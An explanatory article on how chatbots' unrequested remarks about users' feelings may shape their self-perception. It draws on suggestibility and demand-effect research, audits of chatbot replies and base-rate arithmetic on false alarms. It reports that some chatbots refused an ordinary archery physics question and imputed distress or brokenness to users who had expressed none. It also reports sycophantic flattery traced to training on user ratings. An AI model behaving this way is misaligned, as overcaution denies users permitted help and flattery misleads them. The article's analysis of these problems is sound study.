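# How conversational AI shapes users' beliefs and self-perception through suggestion and perceived authority

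## What suggestion is and what a chatbot's remark could change

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, are computer programs that answer people in ordinary language. Their answers sometimes comment on the user's state of mind. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which announces a new model for the company's chatbot ChatGPT, gives an example in which a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. The older model, GPT-5.2 Instant, begins its reply: "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." The user's eight-word question did not mention being broken.

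GPT-5.2 Instant then lists reasons dating in the city is hard, including long working hours, people who expect to move away soon and too much choice on dating apps. It also says the user may be "attracting the same emotionally unavailable archetype" or meeting people in the wrong places. It adds that none of this means the user is unlovable, another word the user had not used. It ends by offering to "diagnose this properly."

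The newer model drops the opening line, which OpenAI calls unnecessary and unhelpful, and which had become a target for users who, as Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* reported, felt "infantilized" by the tone. But GPT-5.3 Instant still describes the user. It tells them that, judging by how they talk about relationships, they tend to want authenticity, emotional connection, respect and depth. (It also mentions that they are about to move to New York, so it may have had earlier conversations to go on. OpenAI shows only the one question.)

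An unrequested remark is a statement about the user's mental state that the user did not ask for. It is not always clear whether the user asked for one. Someone who asks why they can't find love wants to know the causes, which could include something about them, but they may not be asking whether they are broken.

A chatbot's manner comes mostly from its training and its system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company first trains a model on examples of ideal answers, then has it write replies, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The scores reflect accuracy, safety, and whether users like the reply. In April 2025 OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company thinks helped make ChatGPT more flattering. Anthropic's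 *System prompts* explains that the apps for its chatbot Claude use a system prompt at the start of every conversation. The version in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) asks for a warm tone and tells the model to avoid claims about anyone's mental state, including the user's. Written rules do not fully determine what a model does, however, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that its models do not yet fully match the company's framework for their behavior.

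### Suggestion, authority and the self

A suggestion is a statement or question that leads someone to accept an idea without giving them reasons for it. For example, a colleague says "you look tired," and a person who had felt fine starts to feel tired. *Interrogative suggestibility in the elderly* (Biondi, Mazza and colleagues, 2020) quotes a similar definition from the psychologist William McDougall, who wrote in 1919 that the listener must accept the idea with conviction and without logically adequate grounds. By that definition, someone who nods politely but feels as fresh as before has not taken up the suggestion, and someone who checks the mirror and finds dark circles has evidence for the idea. The San Francisco reply includes reasons, good or bad, for its claims about the city, but none for "You're not broken."

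Suggestibility is how readily a person accepts suggestions. It varies with the person and the situation. One person laughs when told "you look tired" and another goes home early, but the first might not laugh after a sleepless night. The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale is a standard test of suggestibility in interviews. An interviewer reads out a short story and asks 20 questions about it, 15 of them misleading, then tells the person that they did badly and asks all the questions again. The score counts how often the person went along with a misleading question and how often they changed an answer under pressure. When Biondi and colleagues gave the test to 172 people aged 55 and over, the oldest group was the most suggestible. They also describe an earlier experiment in which people in their sixties and seventies changed their answers about as often as young adults when the interviewer was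 friendly, and more often when the interviewer was abrupt.

It is unclear how well a score on such a test would predict a person's response to a chatbot's reassurance. The *Italian adaptation of the Multidimensional Iowa Suggestibility Scale (MISS)* notes that researchers have repeatedly looked for a common structure behind the different kinds of suggestibility without agreeing on one.

Perceived authority is the knowledge or standing that a listener credits to a source, whether or not the source has it. Orne (1962) describes its effect in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*. Experimenters asked some acquaintances for a favor and others to take part in a brief experiment. Once people agreed, the experimenters asked them to do five push-ups. The first group usually responded "Why?" and the second "Where?" Orne's group then tried to invent a task so pointless that people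 would refuse it. Volunteers did 224 additions on a sheet of random digits, tore the sheet into at least 32 pieces, and started on the next one. They tended to keep going for several hours, and afterwards explained that it must have been an endurance test or something like it. Nobody had given them a reason for the task, and they supplied one themselves because they assumed that the experimenter had one. These trials were informal, with three or four people in each group, so they show how such obedience can arise but prove little about how common it is.

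Self-perception is what a person thinks they are feeling or are like at a given time. For example, someone waiting to give a speech notices a racing heart and thinks "I'm nervous." Self-concept is the more lasting set of beliefs about one's own traits, abilities and condition, such as "I'm a bad public speaker," which can survive several good speeches. Researchers worry that AI could affect both. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026) reviewed 102 papers on human-computer interaction and found that 62 raised risks to identity, authorship or self-perception. Most of these risks came from the papers' discussion sections, where researchers usually say what might happen, so the figure does not mean that 62 papers demonstrated harm.

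### Three things a remark might change

The remark might change what the San Francisco user says about themselves. They might tell a friend that evening, "I guess I've been feeling a bit broken lately." It might also change what they feel as they read the reply, perhaps bringing relief, or slight alarm that their question sounded so bad. Or it might change what they believe a year later, when they have forgotten the conversation but have come to see themselves as a person with something wrong with them.

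Any of these three outcomes can happen without the others. People describe themselves in ways they don't feel, to be agreeable or to end a conversation. A feeling can be real but pass within hours. A belief can shift without the person ever mentioning it. A lasting change in belief is the most serious outcome and the hardest to observe, since researchers would have to ask again weeks or months later, preferably in a setting that did not remind people of the chatbot.

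Researchers therefore rely mostly on what people say. They ask participants to rate their mood or describe their personality, and treat the answers as measures of what participants feel or believe.

### Why people's own reports can mislead

A demand effect is a change in what participants report because they sense what the experimenter expects. Orne argued that volunteers generally want a study to succeed. They try to be "good subjects," and some ask at the end whether they have ruined the experiment. To be useful, they have to work out what the study is about, and they find clues in campus rumors, the instructions and the procedure.

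Researchers could test the San Francisco reply by asking volunteers how broken they feel, showing them the reply, and asking again. But Orne pointed out that when people take the same test twice with something in between, even the dullest student realizes that somebody expects a change. The volunteers may then report one to oblige the researchers. Asking them afterwards whether they guessed the purpose does not help much, because they know that a yes could spoil their data, and the experimenter does not want to hear it either. In *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, Corneille and Lush cite a study in which researchers told participants the hypothesis at the start, yet none of them admitted to knowing it when interviewed at the end.

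*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately gave participants cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved answers in the expected direction by about a fifth of a standard deviation (g = 0.21). Psychologists regard that as a small effect, but it varied a good deal between studies.

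More recent online studies are somewhat reassuring. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which some of the 2,252 participants were told what result the researchers expected. In one experiment, people divided a dollar between themselves and a stranger. Of those told that the researchers expected more giving, 57% named generous giving as the hypothesis, compared with 14% of those told nothing. Yet the first group gave 35 cents on average and the second gave 32, a difference that chance could easily produce. Such cues also didn't shift answers to a moral dilemma or people's warmth toward their own political side. Pooling the three experiments, the researchers concluded that any effect was unlikely to exceed a fifth of a standard deviation.

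But none of those experiments asked people about their own emotional state, which is what a chatbot's remark would affect. Raising a mood rating by one point costs a participant nothing, unlike giving away more money. Personal topics can also lead people to answer contrary to what they think researchers want. Woodley and colleagues mention a study of regular players of violent video games, who played down their own aggression when they believed the researchers wanted to link it to the games. A volunteer who finds "you're not broken" patronizing might similarly overstate how good they feel.

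It would be wrong to conclude that demand effects are just a polite form of lying. Corneille and Lush distinguish three ways in which participants can meet an expectation. They can fake the response. They can deliberately imagine the experience, as a reader does with a novel, and have real feelings as a result. Or they can produce the experience without realizing that they are doing so, an ability the two psychologists call phenomenological control. Their most striking example is a 1966 experiment in which volunteers had to say whether samples of distilled water contained salt. The water had none. In follow-up interviews about 30% said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted it. (Those interviews were open to demand effects too, so the 30% may be generous.)

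Demand effects make a changed self-report hard to interpret. A volunteer who now says "I feel a bit broken" may be trying to help the researchers, or may really have begun to feel that way because the study led them to expect it. Neither explanation shows that the chatbot's words were the cause or what the volunteer will believe next month. A demand effect is also close to a suggestion itself, so an experiment on the chatbot's influence has to separate it from the experimenter's.

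Researchers can partly address demand effects by giving one group the chatbot's remark and another a different reply, while keeping the study's purpose equally obvious to both. They can also describe the procedure to people who aren't taking part and ask them to predict the results. If those predictions match the participants' actual results, demand remains a possible explanation. Studies with computers often skip such checks. According to *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024), researchers tend to assume that a computerized procedure is immune to some of the biases a human experimenter brings.

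These effects also occur outside the laboratory. Corneille and Lush adopt a later definition of Orne's that covers therapy and other social settings in which people know what role they are supposed to play. A user who types "thanks, I needed to hear that" may have needed to hear it, but may also be responding as people usually do to someone who has tried to be kind.

### From a remark to a belief

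For an unrequested remark to become a lasting belief, the user first has to find it credible, which depends on how much they think the chatbot knows. They also have to remember it, and people may not remember a denial, such as "you're not broken", the way they heard it. Finally, they have to apply the remark to themselves and usually encounter it again, from the chatbot or in their own thoughts, before it becomes part of their self-concept.

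If any of these links breaks, the effect weakens. The San Francisco user might treat the opening as filler, like "have a nice day." They might forget it by the time they reach the part about dating apps, or take it as a remark about single people in general. They might never see another like it. Fewer links are needed for a remark to affect how someone feels in the moment, since it can hurt or comfort a person who will not remember it tomorrow.

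If, to use invented numbers, each of the five steps happened half the time, independently of the others, all five would happen about 3% of the time. The real steps are unlikely to be independent. For example, a user who believes what the chatbot says about them has more reason to come back and talk about themselves again, which gives the chatbot more chances to repeat the remark.

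## When and why chatbots comment on a user's state of mind

A chatbot might comment on a user's feelings because its developer trained it either to respond to signs of distress or to sound warm with everyone. In late 2025, OpenAI announced changes of both kinds about two weeks apart.

### How ChatGPT's manner changed

The first change, meant for emergencies, was an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the update covered conversations with signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (abnormally high mood and energy), conversations about suicide or self-harm, and conversations in which the user seemed to depend on the chatbot at the expense of other people. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped, for example by writing ideal replies or rating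 the model's own. OpenAI also revised its written rules, asking the model to pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. Because users have not spelled these signs out, a model that looks for them has to guess what people are feeling.

One of OpenAI's sample conversations shows the kind of reply the company wanted. A user writes that aircraft are hovering over their house, stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones, and begs for help. The model replies that no aircraft can do that, suggests slow breathing and other ways to calm down, and tells the user that their reaction "doesn't mean you're 'crazy,'" that they are not in trouble and that nobody is judging them. The user had said they were stressed, but had not mentioned being crazy, in trouble or judged. Few people would object to such a reply when the user is this frightened. But chatbots have also made much the same remarks,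 such as "take a breath" and "you're not broken," to people who had asked about something else.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) introduced a "warmer" version of the company's most-used model. Its successor, GPT-5.2 Instant, drew complaints about its tone. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it admitted that GPT-5.2 Instant could come across as "overbearing or making unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions," and promised fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath."

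The company didn't say what caused the behavior. Training for emergencies may have affected ordinary conversations too, or the cause may have been the push for warmth. Both came before GPT-5.2, so their timing doesn't show which was responsible.

Another of OpenAI's examples shows a similar pattern in assumptions about intent. A user asks for help with trajectory calculations for long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant replies that it can't help anyone hit a real target at long range, offers to treat the question as physics or fiction, and asks which it is. GPT-5.3 Instant asks how heavy the arrow is. The older model answers the ordinary questions about archery and dating as though they came from unusual people. It responds as though the first user might be dangerous and the second fears they are broken.

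OpenAI's fix covered less than the problem it had admitted to. GPT-5.3 Instant's reply to the San Francisco user still tells them what they "tend to want," and it still contains denials of personal fault. It begins by saying that when people struggle with dating there, it's usually not because something is wrong with them. Further down it says "You might not be the problem," and near the end it blames a mix of circumstances and adds "Not a personal failure." The first remark is about people in general, so it is easier for the user to ignore than the other two, which are about the user. OpenAI chose this reply to demonstrate the improvement, so it presumably considers such remarks acceptable, at least once the model has started answering the question.

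OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) announced a new default model in May, with shorter answers and fewer unnecessary follow-up questions, which should leave less room for remarks about the user. But the model also draws more on past chats, files and, if the user connects it, email. In OpenAI's example, someone asks which new tea place to try, and the model first notes that they often go to a particular teahouse and "seem to prefer" cleaner teas to sugary ones. That remark is harmless, and users can see and delete some of the material behind it. But after a year of conversations about someone's relationships, such a model could describe that person in much more detail, and the description would probably sound well informed.

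GPT-6 reached ordinary ChatGPT conversations in October 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for that month describe interactive displays and a model that can start answering before it has finished thinking. They list no change in how GPT-5.5 Instant or GPT-6 talks about users' emotions. The omission is only weak evidence that this stayed the same, because a model's manner can change without an announcement.

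### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic publishes the core of the system prompt for its Claude apps. In the April 2026 version for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic instructs Claude to share its concerns openly when someone may be "unknowingly experiencing" symptoms such as mania, psychosis or dissociation (feeling detached from oneself or one's surroundings), and to avoid reinforcing the beliefs involved. Claude can also suggest that the person talk to a professional or someone they trust, and should watch for problems that become clear only later in a conversation.

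This is almost by definition an instruction to make unrequested remarks, since people who don't know they have symptoms can't have asked about them. The prompt includes some protection for users who are well. Reasonable disagreement with Claude does not count as losing touch with reality, and Claude should avoid making condescending assumptions about anyone's judgment or echoing people's feelings in ways that amplify the bad ones. But the model still has to work out which disagreements are reasonable, usually from the user's text alone.

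In long conversations, a model may stop following instructions given many pages earlier. Anthropic addresses this with a "long conversation reminder," a block of text it adds to the end of the user's message. Claude is supposed to follow the reminder where it is relevant and otherwise continue as normal.

Some users have objected that these reminders led Claude to treat ordinary talk as illness. Their complaints are plausible, though they don't establish how often this happened or whether the reminders were always the cause. Each time a reminder repeats the instruction to watch for symptoms, the model checks again and has another chance to find something. The user, who may be in the middle of discussing a novel or a business plan, sees only that Claude has suddenly expressed concern about them.

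In the September 2026 prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic tells the model to avoid claims about anyone's mental state, which is hard to reconcile with the April instruction to share concerns. A model can't easily express concern that someone may be manic without making such a claim. The software developer Willison reported in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) that the newer prompt also drops some rules against fostering dependence, including one against thanking users for reaching out. When Willison questioned Claude, its answers included rules for ending abusive conversations that don't appear in the published prompt. Anthropic evidently gives Claude other instructions that it doesn't publish there, so outsiders often can't trace a remark to a specific rule.

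### Why the companies want models to notice distress

Users in serious distress are a small share of the total but a large number of people. OpenAI estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users (70,000 per 100 million) show possible signs of a psychosis- or mania-related emergency, and about 0.15% (150,000 per 100 million) have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A chatbot that misses these signs may agree with a delusion or give dangerous information to someone who plans to use it.

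Anthropic tested its models on simulated multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 56% of the scenarios, and the later Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 86%. The test also checked for overbearing replies, so not all the failures were missed dangers. Anthropic also runs a separate small model that scans conversations for signs of suicide risk and can display a banner with helplines, whether or not Claude says anything about the user.

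OpenAI reported even larger gains from its October update. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about mental health, the new version of GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the version it replaced. Clinicians found that the new version gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o, an older model, in conversations about severe symptoms and 52% fewer in conversations about suicide.

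*AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the jump from 27% to 92% came from training the model on something too close to the test. It also points out that following a guideline is an improvement only if the guideline is right. The clinicians' ratings give some support to that second doubt. Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered at random.

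These results also come only from conversations in which something seemed to be wrong. OpenAI did not report how often the new version soothes users who are fine, and a test made up of people in distress would not penalize a model that soothed everyone. Anthropic tested whether its models refuse harmless requests related to suicide and self-harm, such as questions about prevention research, and found that Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of them. But that test measures refusals, so it would not count a reply that answers the question in full but begins with "you're not broken."

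Anthropic found a similar tension when it tried to reduce sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It had newer models continue real conversations with older Claude models, some of which may have been sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic attributes Haiku's better score to training that emphasized pushing back, which "can sometimes feel excessive to the user." It reduced that tendency in Opus and accepted a lower score. A company that trains a model to challenge users who are losing touch with reality may face the same choice, because the model will also challenge some users who aren't.

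### What audits of chatbots have found

Outside researchers have not settled how common unrequested remarks are, but several audits from 2026 bear on the question.

The most reassuring study, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026), looked for 53 traits in two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. One trait was premature reassurance, or soothing someone with phrases like "you'll be fine" before finding out what is going on. Another was over-pathologizing, or reading people's experiences as signs of a disorder without enough evidence.

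For each trait, the researchers instructed the model to show it in one set of replies and not in another. They recorded the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while writing, and averaged them over each set. Subtracting one average from the other gives a "persona vector," a direction inside the model that corresponds to the trait:

v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

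The researchers then had the model answer new questions while they added αv to its activations, raising α in steps from 0 to 2.5. A second model scored the replies from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait. The researchers classed a trait as natural, meaning the model shows it by default, if it scored at least 70 with nothing added and adding the vector raised the score by no more than 10 points.

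Both models showed empathy by default, but not premature reassurance or over-pathologizing. However, a model could show a lot of premature reassurance, scoring 60, and still miss the cut-off for a default, and Zeng and colleagues do not report the scores for these two traits. The scoring model, gpt-oss-20b, also graded its own replies. Many of the test questions invited an opinion on the person's mental health, so even a bad answer to them was not an unrequested remark. In one, someone who has been crying since a breakup asks if they are clinically depressed.

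*Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (Sankar, Nafar and colleagues, 2026) reports a less reassuring result. Eight models were given short descriptions of fictional people, including a man with nothing much going wrong in his life who sometimes worries, feels a little sad or sleeps badly. The models wrote out their reasoning and then answered multiple-choice questions about each person, such as how willing they would be to have that person marry into the family. Earlier research that looked only at the final answers had found no stigma toward the man with ordinary troubles, but the models' reasoning contained plenty. Most often, they treated his everyday difficulties as symptoms of mental illness.

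Claude Opus 4.5 received 18 tags for stigmatizing statements about this man, and other models received between 40 and 58. Each model answered 42 questions about him (14 for each of three versions of the character), so most models averaged roughly one tag per answer. The researchers had told the models to act as expert therapists, as many mental health apps do. When they told the models not to play a therapist, the tendency weakened but did not disappear.

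There are several reasons to discount these numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 did the tagging, so its own low count may be biased in its favor, although its tags closely matched human ones on a sample of 100 passages. One question introduced the idea of mental illness by asking how likely the man was to have one. BetterHelp, which sells therapy with human therapists, funded and ran the study and has an interest in finding that chatbots do the job badly. Most importantly, Sankar and colleagues studied what models write about a third person. A model that describes someone's bad sleep as a symptom might not say so to that person.

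Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied replies addressed to the person concerned. They collected 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, and had GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, answer each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. Two other AI models then scored 8,930 of the replies for nine behaviors, and a statistical analysis sorted the behaviors into three groups.

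Soothing, the first group, includes telling people their feelings are understandable, calming them down, and affirming their worth or competence. Reframing means offering another interpretation, explaining why people react as they do, or gently disagreeing about who is in the wrong. Endorsing means agreeing with the user about what caused the problem or who is to blame, or making the situation sound more emotional than the user did. Each soothing behavior appeared in 80% to 93% of replies, each reframing behavior in 68% to 85%, and each endorsing behavior in 19% to 40%.

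"You're not broken" would count as soothing, since it affirms the user's worth. GPT-5.6 Luna still comforts people most of the time when they write about their troubles, but many of these people probably wanted comfort. The model also soothed people who vented more than people who asked for advice, by a little over half a standard deviation, which suggests that it adapts to what they write. Chi and colleagues did not separate comfort that responds to a stated feeling from comfort given when the user hasn't stated one, and only the second kind is an unrequested remark.

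The role given to the model also affected its replies. Both the "friend" and the "therapist" were more soothing than the default, but the friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite. When 94 American adults read some of the replies, they rated the two roles about equally helpful (2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist, on a 0–4 scale). By majority vote, they also missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained annotators had both marked.

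Companies train models partly on what people say they like, so if people can't tell that a reply is endorsing their view of things, their ratings won't discourage it. The same volunteers were better at noticing soothing, spotting 86% of the instances that both annotators had marked, and ChatGPT's users had no trouble noticing "you're not broken." Those users may have enjoyed such lines at first and tired of them later, a change that ratings of single replies would not capture.

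### Why most alarms about a rare condition are false

Suppose a chatbot commented on users' mental health only when it detected signs of serious illness. Most of those comments would still be wrong unless its detector was extremely accurate, because serious illness is rare.

OpenAI estimates that 700 of every million weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the other 999,300 users would flag 630 people correctly and 9,993 wrongly, so about 6% of its flags would be right. It would also miss 70 people.

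Changing the assumptions changes the result, but some of them matter much more than others.

| People with signs, per million | Share caught | Share of the rest wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 90% | 1% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 700 | 99% | 1% | 693 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 350 | 90% | 1% | 315 | 9,997 | 3% |
| 700 | 90% | 0.1% | 630 | 999 | 39% |
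| 700 | 50% | 0.1% | 350 | 999 | 26% |
| 700 | 90% | 0.01% | 630 | 100 | 86% |
| 50,000 | 90% | 1% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% |

Wrongly flagging fewer healthy people raises the share of correct flags far more than catching nearly everyone who is ill does. For half its flags to be right, a detector that catches 90% of cases can wrongly flag only about one in 1,600 of the people without signs.

The last row shows the result of applying the detector only to a group in which the signs are common. The 5% is invented, but it might fit people who write about strange experiences, like the user who believed that aircraft were stealing their thoughts. A concerned reply to such a person is much more likely to be warranted than one to somebody asking about dating.

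OpenAI's measuring system probably produces fewer false positives than the first row assumes. If it wrongly flagged 1% of users, OpenAI's weekly estimate would have been over 1%, not 0.07%, unless the company corrected for the errors. But false positives still make the 0.07% uncertain. OpenAI acknowledges that its system produces some, because a stricter one would miss too many real cases, and that small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably. Some of the 700 people may be fine, and the system may have missed others.

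A chatbot that assesses a user's state of mind during a conversation has more chances to raise a false alarm than a system that reviews conversations afterwards, because it makes a new judgment with every message. Suppose it wrongly detects a problem in one message out of 1,000, and a healthy user sends 100 messages a week. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm that week is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or nearly 10%.

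### Weighing a missed case against a false alarm

Flagging can be worthwhile even when most flags are wrong. The first set of assumptions gives about 16 false alarms for every correct one, so the policy is worthwhile if a correct alarm does more than about 16 times as much good as a false alarm does harm. It easily meets that standard if a correct alarm might save a life and a false one only irritates somebody. This is the best argument for the companies' approach, and it would hold even if false alarms were much more common.

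But it depends on the remark doing some good. Someone in a manic episode may feel wonderful and dismiss a chatbot's concern. If the remark helps one in 20 of the people who need it, the 630 correct flags help about 32 people, with more than 300 false alarms for each person helped. A false alarm may also do more than irritate if it leads healthy people to wonder whether they are ill, and how often naming a problem does harm is disputed. People who have had several false alarms may also ignore a correct one.

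The argument also doesn't cover every unrequested remark. The San Francisco user, for example, showed no sign of an emergency. If GPT-5.2 Instant says "you're not broken" to almost anyone with a personal question, the remark doesn't help identify people in danger, and the only justification for it is that some users like it.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the chatbot does. Claude can decline to agree with a strange belief without saying anything about the person who holds it, and a healthy user might not notice. A banner with a helpline number is more intrusive but easy to ignore. Asking "has something happened?" lets the user say whether anything is wrong. Telling someone that they seem to be losing touch with reality is far more serious, and a developer could reasonably require much stronger evidence for that than for declining to agree.

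## Why people give weight to what a chatbot says

Suppose a user complains about a long week and a chatbot replies, "You seem burnt out." If the chatbot is wrong, the remark does little harm to a user who dismisses it. Whether the user believes it depends largely on how good a judge of burnout they think the chatbot is, which they usually have to guess.

### How much a remark should change a belief

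Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the size of the change that a remark justifies:

posterior odds = prior odds × (how often the source says this when it is true ÷ how often it says this when it is false)

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The prior odds are the user's odds before the remark, and the posterior odds are what the user's odds should be after it.

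A user might think there is a 10% chance that they are burnt out, and believe that the chatbot says "you seem burnt out" to 80% of people who are burnt out and 10% of people who aren't. On those beliefs, hearing it multiplies the odds that they are burnt out by 80 ÷ 10 = 8, from 1:9 to 8:9, which is a 47% chance (8/17). But if the chatbot actually says it to 60% of people who aren't burnt out, the odds should be multiplied by only 80 ÷ 60 = 4/3, giving 4:27, or a 13% chance (4/31).

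This user did the arithmetic correctly and was right about how often the chatbot recognizes burnout. They trusted the remark too much because they misjudged the false-alarm rate, which is how often the chatbot makes the remark to people it doesn't fit. They had adequate grounds only for raising their estimate from 10% to 13%, so the rest of the increase is suggestion in McDougall's sense.

| Belief before the remark | Chatbot says it to burnt-out people | Chatbot says it to others | Belief the remark justifies |
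|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| 10% | 80% | 60% | 13% |
| 10% | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| 10% | 40% | 10% | 31% |
| 10% | 80% | 1% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| 50% | 80% | 60% | 57% |

When a chatbot says the same thing to everyone, a user learns nothing about themselves from hearing it, even if it fits them well. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, soothes most people who write about their troubles, so being soothed by it tells a user little about themselves.

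Users see only their own conversations, so they can't easily tell whether a chatbot says the same thing to everyone. A person with a gloomy friend, by contrast, soon notices that the friend thinks everybody looks exhausted. ChatGPT's users could recognize "you're not broken" as a stock phrase partly because so many of them complained about it in public. A remark that sounds tailored to one person is harder to recognize this way.

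Users can also trust a chatbot too little. If the chatbot really made the remark to only 10% of people who weren't burnt out, a user who ignored it would leave their estimate of the chance that they were burnt out at 10% when they should have raised it to 47%.

### Expertise and obedience

People rarely know how often a source is wrong, so they rely on signs of credibility. In 1951, the Yale psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on current issues and varied the name of the source. One article, on atomic submarines, was attributed to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A net 23% or so of opinions shifted toward the article when the source was credible, compared with about 7% when it wasn't. A month later the difference had vanished, apparently because students remembered the claims better than who had made them.

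Later work found that the source matters less when people have a reason to think hard. In a 1981 experiment by Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman, students heard a case for compulsory final exams. The speaker's expertise mattered most to students who thought the exams would start after they had left, while those who expected to take them paid more attention to the arguments. A user told "you seem burnt out" by a chatbot has every reason to think hard about whether it is true, but the statement contains no argument, so they can judge it only by its source.

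Obedience research is a poorer guide to chatbots, although it is the best-known work on authority. At Yale in the early 1960s, Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he answered a question wrongly. The man was an accomplice and the shocks weren't real. In the most famous version, 26 of 40 volunteers (65%) continued to the maximum of 450 volts. The share was 48% when Milgram moved the experiment to a shabby office building, and about 21% when the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone.

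Orne argued in 1968 that many of Milgram's volunteers had probably guessed that nobody was getting hurt. The psychologist Gina Perry later found records of such doubts in Milgram's archives, along with evidence that the experimenter often departed from his script to keep people going. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that volunteers cooperated because they believed in the scientific project. They note that the prompt most like a direct order was the least effective.

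Milgram also measured whether people obeyed, and many protested as they obeyed, so the experiments don't show that authority changed their beliefs. Unlike Milgram's experimenter, a chatbot isn't physically present, and the user can close the window at any time.

Open appeals to authority may put some people off. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) added cues such as authority, urgency and social proof to some of the paragraphs its participants read. Average trust was 3.90 with the cues and 3.97 without them. The participants were highly educated and comfortable with technology, and may have recognized the cues as sales language.

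### Treating computers like people

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It searched for keywords and turned the user's statements into questions without understanding them. Someone who mentioned their mother, for example, might be asked to talk more about their family. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. This is only one anecdote, and she may have wanted privacy without believing that the program understood her.

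In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford tested the idea that people respond to computers socially, which they called "computers are social actors." In one study, people who had used a computer tutor rated it more kindly when they gave the rating on that computer than when they gave it on a different one, much as they might avoid criticizing a teacher to their face. Yet people in these studies generally denied that computers had feelings or deserved politeness.

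The tendency to treat computers as if they were human may be strongest with technology that still feels new. In 2023 Evelien Heyselaar repeated one of the original experiments on this tendency with desktop computers and found that people no longer treated them that way. In *Vibe Check*, Desai and Rahman argue that the tendency has grown stronger with conversational software because its language has become more fluent. They built three versions of an assistant that differed only in how strongly they expressed a personality, and found that this difference affected how reliable the assistant seemed to people doing practical tasks.

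People can be polite to a computer without believing it. But if a change of style alone can make an assistant seem more reliable, then people judge its accuracy partly by its style, which has no bearing on accuracy.

### Sounding as if it knows

Confidence is another unreliable sign that an answer is correct. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) notes that users tend to equate confident output with reliability, and gives the example of a model that named the wrong winner of an engineering award and put its confidence at 93%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in answers presented as their own with their confidence in answers presented as the user's. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was presented as the user's but as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's. The models' confidence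 was largely independent of whether an answer was correct, so it gives users little reason to believe what a model says.

Chatbots also give more reasons than most people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a £97 lottery and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, some discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. ChatGPT wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 64.5 for the human advisers, and more often shared facts and explained its recommendations. People rated it much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. Many chatbot users have no human adviser to compare it with directly, but they may still compare it with half-hearted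 replies they remember getting from strangers.

Some of this trust is deserved, because an adviser who gives relevant facts often does know more. But it can mislead people who don't notice when the facts or the reasoning are bad.

In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants thought they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on subjects they knew. One said they sometimes noticed because an answer seemed oddly worded, which would not help with a well-written mistake. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when it was poorly justified.

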